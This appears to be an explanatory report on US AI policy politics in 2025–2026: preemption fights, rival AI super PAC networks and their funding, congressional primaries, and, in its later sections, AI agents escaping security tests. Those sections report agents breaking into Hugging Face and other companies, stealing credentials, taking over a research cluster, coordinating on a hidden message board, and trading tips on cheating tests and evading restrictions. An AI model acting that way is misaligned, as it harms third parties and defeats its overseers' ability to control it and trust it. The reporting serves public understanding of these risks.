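Altman and Newsom had changed their positions the most since the first hearings, in opposite directions. Altman changed what he asked Congress for, while Newsom signed a law on a subject where he had earlier vetoed a bill. Blackburn and Cantwell favored national rules throughout, provided they protected people at least in the areas the two senators cared about.

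| Actor | Earlier position | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Backed Cruz's compromise in June 2025, by Cruz's account | Asked Congress for preemption; signed an order against state AI laws |
| Ted Cruz | Sponsored the Senate moratorium | Still favored preemption, despite voting to remove the moratorium |
| Marsha Blackburn | Wanted a national privacy law in 2023 | Sponsored the amendment against the moratorium; wanted child safety and privacy laws before preemption |
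| Maria Cantwell | Opposed the moratorium from June 2025 | Wanted a federal framework that protects consumers |
| Gavin Newsom | Vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 | Signed SB 53 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Proposed federal licensing in 2023 | Opposed approval before release and separate state rules |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Cautiously favored the amended SB 1047 | Opposed the ten-year moratorium; his company endorsed SB 53 |
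| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed SB 1047 | Funded Leading the Future |

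## Two rival networks of AI super PACs, August 2025 to July 2026

### Leading the Future's founders and aims

Eight weeks after the Senate removed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, some of its supporters started a super PAC called Leading the Future. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*, reported that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the moratorium. The super PAC's launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), listed as supporters Andreessen Horowitz, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, the AI search company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. OpenAI was not on the list, and the Brockmans gave their own money.

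Two strategists, one from each party, run the network. Josh Vlasto, also Fairshake's spokesman, used to work for Schumer and former New York governor Andrew Cuomo. Zac Moffatt heads a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. The two said a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation, and that their group would be the "counterforce." Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, sees the network as a direct response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

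The main super PAC raises nearly all the money and passes part of it to two others, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. The ads in a Republican primary therefore come from a committee that has never supported a Democrat. A nonprofit, Build American AI, promotes the industry's legislative agenda. When it launched in October 2025, it was preparing a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal rather than state rules, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

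Leading the Future described what it wanted from candidates in general terms. At its launch, it said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation," help China overtake the United States or delay AI's benefits, along with "those who support that agenda." In January 2026, Moffatt and Vlasto told NOTUS that candidates "who grasp the stakes" could expect the group's help. By April, they promised to judge candidates on "their commitment to advancing a national regulatory framework on AI" that would create jobs and protect families, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The group did not say in any of these statements which state laws the framework should override or which federal duties should replace them.

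### Why its totals differ

In its launch statement, the network put its initial funding at more than $100 million "already committed," meaning promised. In January 2026 it announced $125 million, with $70 million of it still in cash. The $125 million was about two and a half times the $50.3 million in the main super PAC's FEC filing. Almost all of the $50.3 million came from Brockman, his wife, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had each given $12.5 million. Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to American Mission. In total, the three super PACs had received about $51 million from outside the network.

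The remaining $74 million or so of the announced total does not appear in the federal filings for 2025. Some of it may have gone to Build American AI or to state committees, which do not report to the FEC. If the network added up what each group received, it also counted transfers between its groups twice, including $5 million to each of the two smaller super PACs.

The $125 million the network announced in January 2026 probably included some pledges that were not paid until February. Andreessen and Horowitz gave a second $25 million that month, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a profile that draws on FEC filings. But the total the network announced in April was just over $140 million, only about $15 million more than in January.

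The main super PAC received very little after February. It had about $51 million at the end of March, sent $20 million to Think Big and American Mission, and had $31.5 million left at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. New donations in those three months can hardly have exceeded its running costs. The two Andreessen Horowitz founders had given $50 million of the roughly $75 million it had raised since its launch, and the Brockmans had given $25 million. The network had many well-known supporters, but losing either pair's donations would have put it in serious trouble.

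### Public First and its conditions for preemption

Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, started Public First a few months after Leading the Future was founded. They wanted to promote AI safeguards and counter the industry's $100 million, according to a news summary from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. They copied Leading the Future's structure. Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, and Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats. A third super PAC, also called Public First, works with both parties. All three are affiliated with a nonprofit, Public First Action, which raises most of the money and does not have to name its donors.

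Public First Action wrote a questionnaire for candidates for Congress, governor or attorney general. It covered company transparency, children, jobs, national security, whistleblower protection, and how to divide AI regulation between the federal government and the states, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). The questions about national security and whistleblowers relate to catastrophic risk, but the rest are mostly about harms that worry ordinary voters.

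The two networks disagree less about preemption than their fight suggests. Both say they want national rules, but Public First wants to keep state laws until strong federal ones exist. In an article that Rep. Lieu's office republished, Carson said that preemption is a natural part of the constitutional order if Washington produces a "comprehensive federal approach to these problems." On children's safety, Blackburn took a position close to Public First's in 2025, and Public First Action's first advertisement, in February 2026, supported her. It praised her Kids Online Safety Act and her TRUMP America AI Act, a bill to turn the president's call for a national framework into law.

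### Anthropic's gift and the limit on its use

On February 12, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action. The company wrote that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations opposed to its side and that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines." It wanted transparency from frontier developers, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposed preemption of state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. Three of these four priorities related to the worst risks from AI, which made the gift unusual among large political donations on either side.

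Most journalists took Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action for campaign money. Bloomberg Government, for example, ran the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). In April, Anthropic told Transformer that it had barred Public First Action from using the gift to influence federal elections. Neither organization had mentioned this restriction in the previous two months. Anthropic disclosed it only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

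The misunderstanding probably helped Public First, as Transformer argued. Politicians who believed a very rich company would defend them had less reason to fear Leading the Future, and other donors had more reason to give. At that point Public First's three super PACs had reported spending only $3.48 million, and Transformer suggested the network might be a "paper tiger."

The restriction matters less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, money for public education can pay for staff, polling and advertisements about policy that Public First Action would otherwise have funded from other gifts, which frees those gifts for elections. Second, lawyers usually read the tax rules as letting a nonprofit of this kind spend just under half its money on campaigns, so each dollar it spends on education allows it to spend almost another dollar on elections, if it can find a donor willing to pay for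 that.

Educational ads can also look a lot like campaign ads. Public First Action ran an ad saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer," a Democrat, and asking viewers to call him and urge him to stand strong for AI safeguards. Because the ad did not tell anyone how to vote, the IRS would not necessarily treat it as political activity.

Anthropic's employees were free to give to the super PACs. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, Dario Amodei gave $1 million in May, and he and five colleagues gave about $3.15 million in total. Most of the colleagues' money arrived in the second week of June, about two weeks before the primary that mattered most to the network.

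Public First's totals are harder to check than Leading the Future's. In February Carson spoke of nearly $50 million raised, without saying which of the groups had raised it. In April he said that Public First Action had more than $50 million in cash. By June 30 the group claimed to have raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had not yet given any more than its earlier $20 million, so at least $60 million had come from donors whom the group, which campaigns for transparency from AI companies, has not named.

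### Meta and other donors

Meta joined neither network and concentrated on state politics. A super PAC it backed spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries for state offices, including comptroller and legislative seats, according to The Texas Tribune. Meta has AI data centers in Texas, where the leaders of both legislative chambers have made data centers a priority for 2027. In California, it funds a super PAC focused on AI policy and, with Google, another focused on state legislative races. With Congress stalled, it made sense for Meta to spend money where lawmakers were about to make decisions about data centers.

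Two smaller groups supported regulation. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire, founded one of them, a super PAC called You Can Push Back. The other, Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, had only about $400,000 at the end of June.

### The primaries in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois

The networks first spent heavily on House primaries in March 2026. The table shows their spending in support of the main candidates. The Texas figures cover spending only up to mid-March at the latest, when three of these contests were heading for runoffs on May 26.

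| State | Candidate | Network | Spent in support | Result in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Chris Gober (R) | Leading the Future | $747,000 | Won |
| Texas | Jessica Steinmann (R) | Leading the Future | $511,000 | Won |
| Texas | Jace Yarbrough (R) | Leading the Future | $130,000 | Won after his runoff opponent withdrew |
| Texas | Tom Sell (R) | Leading the Future | $579,000 | Runoff |
| Texas | Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Public First | $480,000 | Runoff |
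| Texas | Colin Allred (D) | Public First | $150,000 | Runoff |
| North Carolina | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Won |
| North Carolina | Valerie Foushee (D) | Public First | $1.6 million | Won narrowly |
| Illinois | Melissa Bean (D) | Leading the Future | $1.1 million | Won |
| Illinois | Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Leading the Future | $1.4 million | Lost |

Most of the ads in Texas did not mention AI. American Mission's ad for Gober, who used to be the chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC, called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior." It came closest to mentioning AI in a line about investing in technology to "defeat China." Steinmann's ad promised to advance American innovation, support the police and make life more affordable. Polls showed that most voters were skeptical of AI and did not want data centers nearby, so the network had a stronger reason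 to avoid mentioning AI than Fairshake had to avoid mentioning crypto in 2024.

The Texas victories are weak evidence of how much the money mattered, because American Mission chose open seats and candidates who already agreed with it. It entered Sell's race only after he had won 40% of the vote, more than twice any rival's share, and then spent $579,000 on his runoff. Gober's race is stronger evidence of the network's influence, since American Mission paid for almost half of all the advertising on his behalf. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the aim was to "elect kindred spirits," rather than to change the minds of candidates who disagreed. New members also have little say over which bills move forward.

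Some of Public First's choices in Texas were surprising. Defending Our Values spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, a Republican who said she wanted clear, uniform national rules and hoped to help turn Trump's AI framework into law. That framework, which the White House had just published, asked Congress to override state AI laws that imposed "undue burdens." Leading the Future could have supported her for the same positions.

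In North Carolina, Nida Allam, a county commissioner challenging Foushee from the left, ran an advertisement attacking her for benefiting from "AI-backed super PACs." Allam said in it that the AI company behind them had "powered Trump's attacks on Iran." Anthropic's model Claude had reportedly played a part in the American strikes (The Intercept, 2026). Foushee won, but by a much smaller margin than when she beat Allam in 2022. The advertisement may have lost her votes, although Allam was also appealing to Democrats who wanted younger leaders. Foushee said donations did not influence her work, and in her victory statement she listed regulating AI among her priorities, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*.

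The network's one clear defeat that month was in Illinois, where Jackson lost to Donna Miller, a county commissioner. Jackson, a former congressman who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013, had signaled his support for the AI industry in op-eds and ads before Think Big spent money to support him, according to Capitol Fax's *Catching up with the congressionals* (2026). Another outside group spent more than $4 million on ads for Miller, nearly three times what Think Big spent on Jackson.

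The Associated Press also reported in Fortune (2026) that Jobs and Democracy had spent about $1 million attacking Jackson, which would mean the two networks had already fought each other directly in March. The figure is probably a mistake, because Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which links to the FEC filings, shows no AI super PAC spending against him, and Citation Needed shows no spending by Public First's super PACs against any Democrat.

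Leading the Future announced these results as a string of wins and pledged $1.5 million for three more Republicans, in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, according to Fox News. All three were running in reliably Republican districts, and Trump had already endorsed two of them. Like Fairshake, the network was building its winning record partly by backing candidates who were likely to win anyway.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

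New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is so Democratic that the primary effectively decides who represents it. Alex Bores, a 35-year-old state assemblyman who once worked for the data company Palantir, entered the race in October 2025 to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future soon made Bores its first target.

Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models, in the Assembly. Leading the Future supported the version Governor Hochul signed, but it spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stricter one, according to the article that Rep. Lieu's office republished. He also wanted frontier companies to test their models against safety standards before releasing them, and told Quartz that he didn't mind having the PAC against him if it put him on "the right side of history." The network never ran a similar campaign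 against Micah Lasher, another assemblyman in the race, although Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. Legislators in other states could have concluded that they could safely sponsor a disclosure law but not a ban on releasing dangerous models.

An early advertisement against Bores was openly about AI policy, unlike those in Texas. It warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation," according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). This was the industry's own argument, and few Democratic primary voters in Manhattan had reason to find it alarming.

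By February 19 Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Jobs and Democracy had entered the race with $450,000 in support of him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the end of the race the two networks had spent $21.3 million, about $13 million for Bores and $8 million against him. Sledge calculated that they spent $50.7 million on all the 2026 primaries, so this race accounted for more than 40% of their primary spending. Rogelberg's total of $27 million includes other groups that backed Bores, which raises the spending for him to $19 million. Larsen's super PAC had spent nearly $2 million of that by the eve of the vote.

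Voters could find out that Jobs and Democracy, a pro-safety group, had paid for the advertisements for Bores, but most of the group's money is impossible to trace to its donors. Between April and June, it received $3.3 million from the Public First super PAC, which names its donors, and nearly $10 million from Public First Action, which does not. Under the terms of Anthropic's $20 million gift, that money could not legally have paid for the advertisements.

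Lasher won on June 23 with 39% of the vote. Bores finished second, a few thousand votes behind, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, was a distant third. Lasher was the favorite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, contributed $10 million to help him. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs and the environment. He promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores, and later called for more.

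The two sides drew different conclusions from the result. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reported the view of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws. Calvin said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and credited the backlash with carrying him almost to victory. He also noticed that the network didn't celebrate. When Axios asked about the result, Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who favored a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." The launch statement had not used the word "guardrails," so the tone had changed, but Vlasto did not say what the guardrails would be.

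Public First also treated the loss as progress. A week later, Carson said the effort to counter opponents of regulation was "winning." Kovacevich, who was more critical of both sides, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future had failed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, and that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion." Bores lost even though Public First and its allies had outspent those attacking him by more than two to one, so the result was worse for them than Carson admitted.

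### Did the attack deter other legislators?

The attack could still have been worth $8 million to Leading the Future if it frightened politicians elsewhere. Molly White, a researcher who tracks crypto and AI money, told NPR before the vote that one new member of Congress was unlikely to have an enormous impact on AI law. She thought a main purpose of the super PACs was to send a message to other candidates, and that the winning side would use its victories as a threat. Kovacevich similarly said the message was that anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input could expect to become a target.

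The clearest cases from the same week suggest that the threat did not make legislators drop or weaken their bills, or stop talking about AI. Lasher won with a record on AI regulation close to Bores's. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, won his election for the state senate after publicly attacking AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. The White House had pressed him earlier in the year to drop an AI transparency bill, and he said he would keep working on the issue.

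But these two cases are weak evidence that the spending doesn't deter legislators. Both men had committed themselves before the campaign ended, and a threat is more likely to work on someone who has not yet sponsored anything. A legislator who decides not to write a bill leaves no record of that decision. Ian Vandewalker, a campaign finance expert at the Brennan Center, told The Texas Tribune that the spending alone means policymakers will probably listen to the industry and "may be afraid of making them angry."

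The threat is weaker because the network did not go on to attack anyone else. According to Citation Needed, it spent $8.2 million against Democrats over the whole 2026 election cycle, the same amount it spent against Bores. It spent nothing against Republicans. Bores nearly won, and he lost to a co-sponsor of the same law. Fairshake built its reputation by attacking several candidates, such as Sherrod Brown and Katie Porter, who then lost to people the industry preferred or at least feared less.

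The claim that the attack publicized Bores has better support. The many advertisements seem mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field, as NPR observed on the eve of the vote. But Calvin gives the attackers too much credit. Candidates often poll in single digits when few voters have heard of them, and Bores had $19 million in friendly super PAC spending to make him better known. The attack did matter indirectly, because without it Jobs and Democracy would have had less reason to choose this race and his fundraisers would have had no attacker to raise money against.

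Publicity for Bores also differed from publicity for AI safety. Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, in which AI had risen in importance to voters more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. The attack drew much more attention from donors and journalists than it could have from voters outside Manhattan. Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in the ten days around the primary, which its organizers attributed to a backlash against the industry's super PACs. If that figure is right, Public First Action raised more than twice as much in ten days as Leading the Future had spent against Bores in eight months.

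### The networks after the New York primary

On July 21 Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action another $20 million, bringing its total to $40 million. This time it stated the restriction openly and more broadly, saying that neither gift could be used to influence an election for any federal, state or local office. It also asked lawmakers for much more than it had in February. It wrote that transparency was no longer enough because its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and that governments should be able to check companies' safety claims, fine the companies, and "slow or block" the release of models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. California's law, which Anthropic had supported, and New York's allowed fines but gave officials no power to slow or block a release.

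A few days earlier, Public First Action had announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who favored AI rules, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The project began with more than $7 million in ads featuring Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds of Florida. More ads were to support a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter control of advanced chips, and members who had worked to keep preemption out of the defense bill. The project would also pay for polls of conservatives. Stewart said that AI companies had spent millions telling Washington that any guardrail was an attack on innovation, and that "Republicans know better."

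The project was a sensible use of Public First's money, since most of the Republicans it praised already had a record on chips or state laws and needed only a reason to stick to it. But both networks defined allies loosely. Export controls on chips are popular with Republicans who worry about China, and a senator can support them without wanting any safety rules for American companies. In February, Leading the Future had set aside $5 million to help Donalds win the Florida governor's race.

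## AI agents that escaped their tests, and the companies' calls for a slowdown, summer 2026

On July 21, the day Anthropic announced its second $20 million gift to Public First Action, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's computers during a test. Two years earlier, House Democrats from California had opposed SB 1047 partly because it dealt with "hypothetical existential risks." Supporters of stricter rules could now cite real cases in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had done serious things that no human had asked for. Nobody reported deaths, or damage close to the $1 billion threshold in California's law. The political argument was mostly about what the incidents meant for more capable models and how long the companies had known.

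### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack by giving them very hard security problems. The usual safeguards were reduced, and the models supposedly had no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems. Agents stuck on these problems rarely gave up. They got onto the internet, shared what they had found with one another, and searched other companies' systems for the answers. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage.

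The trouble had started two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal system that was not meant for messages. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both behaviors in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the agents' improvised message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity knocked out the internal system. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new message board by July 8, and on July 11 they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

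Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity in its own network on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Clement Delangue, a cofounder of Hugging Face, wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated, and added, "Turns out it did!" (FBC News carried the remark.)

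The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took passwords and a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) said in an update on July 28 that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. Inside OpenAI, they took full control of a research cluster. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The break-in did not help the agents, because most of them already had the answer they needed and were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

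OpenAI's critics mostly accept its dates but dispute its account of what it knew. Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman in September that OpenAI had known about the message boards by May and "let the evaluations continue anyway," as quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had seen. That may well be true, but it is a weak defense because the responders to the June alert had also seen the message board by then. At least two groups of employees therefore had evidence that never reached the people deciding whether to restart the tests.

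People also disagreed about how alarming the incident was, and *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) collected some of their reactions. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident for the evaluation group METR, said it felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover that begins inside the AI company itself. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the alarm "another Covid hoax." OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot," but also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. That finding is less reassuring about the most capable models than about the product, because companies test those models internally before such protections are in place.

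### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own security tests. The review began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, with the first break-in in April. It notified the victims on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins, so the public might never have learned of them without the review.

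In the most serious case, a model took passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to gain further access. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

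Anthropic argued that these were mainly operational failures. Because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the test environment, its instructions wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models already had internet access, so they did not have to break out. Semafor judged the case "less dramatic" than OpenAI's.

The explanation fits the start of each incident better than the end. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, realized in all four of its runs that the company was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Only the newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging but acknowledged that three isolated incidents are too few to show a trend.

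### The German website

On September 4, a group of independent researchers published evidence that agents had taken over DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers that anyone can edit. They found more than 15,000 edits in which agents traded tips on cheating on tests, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. The activity began in May and lasted about two months. Nobody has reported stolen data, and the direct harm was to the website.

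The main dispute is over OpenAI's silence. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the German activity for weeks. Four people said that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the investigation beyond Hugging Face. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged the investigation, and said the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and did not belong in a report about it. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) points out that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published its story, and did not say when it had found out.

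| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | From July 11 | Staff saw warning signs from late May; OpenAI identified the break-in on July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face; July 21 from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| OpenAI agents on DseWiki | From May, for about two months | Weeks before September 4, according to Reuters' sources; OpenAI has given no date | September 4 |

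OpenAI had little legal reason to tell Americans sooner. The conservative American Enterprise Institute noted that the Hugging Face incident would not have required a report under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York, even though incident reporting was one of the main duties in California's law. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, and the European Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent one about the wiki, but did not confirm when. Representative Pat Ryan, a New York Democrat, complained that OpenAI had refused to tell him and a colleague whether it knew of incidents similar to the one involving Hugging Face.

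On September 11 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. On September 25 OpenAI said it was reviewing incidents in which agents searching federal government websites had gone beyond their instructions. Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI had by then notified dozens of third parties of improper activity. Outside researchers had uncovered many of the incidents. The number of cases known by late September therefore depended partly on how hard people had looked, so it is a poor measure of whether the models were getting worse.

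### The researchers' warnings

On June 4, before the disclosures, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from a way to slow or briefly halt frontier AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, rather than "private companies acting alone," as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On July 28, a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). They did not call for a slowdown yet. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

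The warnings in September were blunter. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, the work of making models act as people intend, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI could cause human extinction at more than 10%.

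Joe Benton, who had worked on an Anthropic safety team, announced his resignation on September 11. He wrote that many safety researchers felt their companies were "trapped in a race to build superintelligence," in which stopping would only let less careful people take over.

These researchers know more than almost anyone about how companies train and test frontier models, which makes them credible when they say there is no plan, as Hubinger conceded while still working at Anthropic. But there is no record of similar events from which to calculate the odds of extinction, so their estimates are best read as a measure of how worried they are.

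### Amodei's and Altman's calls

On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown, according to a *New York Times* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). He warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*, 2026). He had grown more worried about AI that helps build its successors, which he said "must be pursued very carefully, if at all." He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

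Anthropic was already carrying out one part of Amodei's plan alone. The rest needed cooperation among companies and among governments, including authoritarian ones. That position differed from an earlier essay, in which he wrote that authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones stopped, and that he did not see how anyone could convince them otherwise.

Altman told Fortune in an interview published the same day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had work to do on safety and on how industry and governments could cooperate. He also promised that OpenAI would adopt one of Amodei's proposals, but he did not call for a global slowdown in either statement. Sixteen months earlier, he had warned senators against government approval of new models. Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote that "Dario is right."

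### OpenAI's pauses in training

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. On August 26, the company said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Reuters described the pause as brief. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, a more capable model that the company found harder to monitor.

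On September 25, hours after the disclosure about government websites, OpenAI announced that it had again paused training of its latest models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again. The pause went beyond what American law required. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop and what safeguards would be enough to restart, and it did not promise to stop selling its existing models.

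### Why Congress did little at first

When Irwin asked around Capitol Hill in early September whether Congress might respond to the incidents, she got polite dismissals. The Senate was in recess until September 14. House Republican leaders had brought members back briefly to pass a funding bill, then canceled two more weeks of session so members could campaign. The House had one working week left before the November elections, and the Senate had three. After the elections, Congress would be busy with the annual defense bill. It was also dealing with the budget, the war with Iran and several ethics scandals.

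Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Lori Trahan each asked for hearings on Hugging Face. Twenty representatives asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule them. House Democrats also sent letters to OpenAI and Anthropic on August 10. A congressional staffer told Irwin that the requests for hearings had vanished "into the August recess void."

The calendar is a good explanation for the lack of new laws, which would have taken months in any case, but a weaker one for the lack of hearings. The members Irwin named as asking for hearings were Democrats and Sanders, an independent who sits with them, while Republicans controlled the committees. Trump had given Republicans little encouragement, complaining on August 7 that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business," according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. But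 a chairman who wanted to act could at least demand documents during a recess, and Hawley opened his inquiry into OpenAI by September 10, before the Senate had returned.

### Did the warnings serve the companies' interests?

Anthropic published its June post about a pause days after filing confidentially to go public, when it was worth $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing," or advertising its products by calling them dangerously powerful.

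Others suspected that the large labs wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Critics raised the same objection to the staff statement in July. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, also objected that the companies "could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* called the suspicion about competitors "a charge, not a proven motive."

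Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argued from the left that the real reason for a slowdown could be money, since Anthropic and OpenAI were spending it so fast. Amodei's essay suggested letting the biggest companies coordinate their pace, which Wimbish and Dayen called "cartelization." They also took his remark that the public needed "a stake" in AI as a request for taxpayers' money. Their worry about coordination has a legal basis. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, wrote that antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors and might prevent the labs from pausing together. An exemption for safety would have to be narrow, or the companies could use it to limit competition on price and products too.

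The companies' main reply to Sinofsky was that a lab that stopped alone would only lose its place to a rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. The argument is reasonable but also convenient for a company that wants to continue. OpenAI's pauses showed that a lab can stop some work temporarily without anyone else's agreement.

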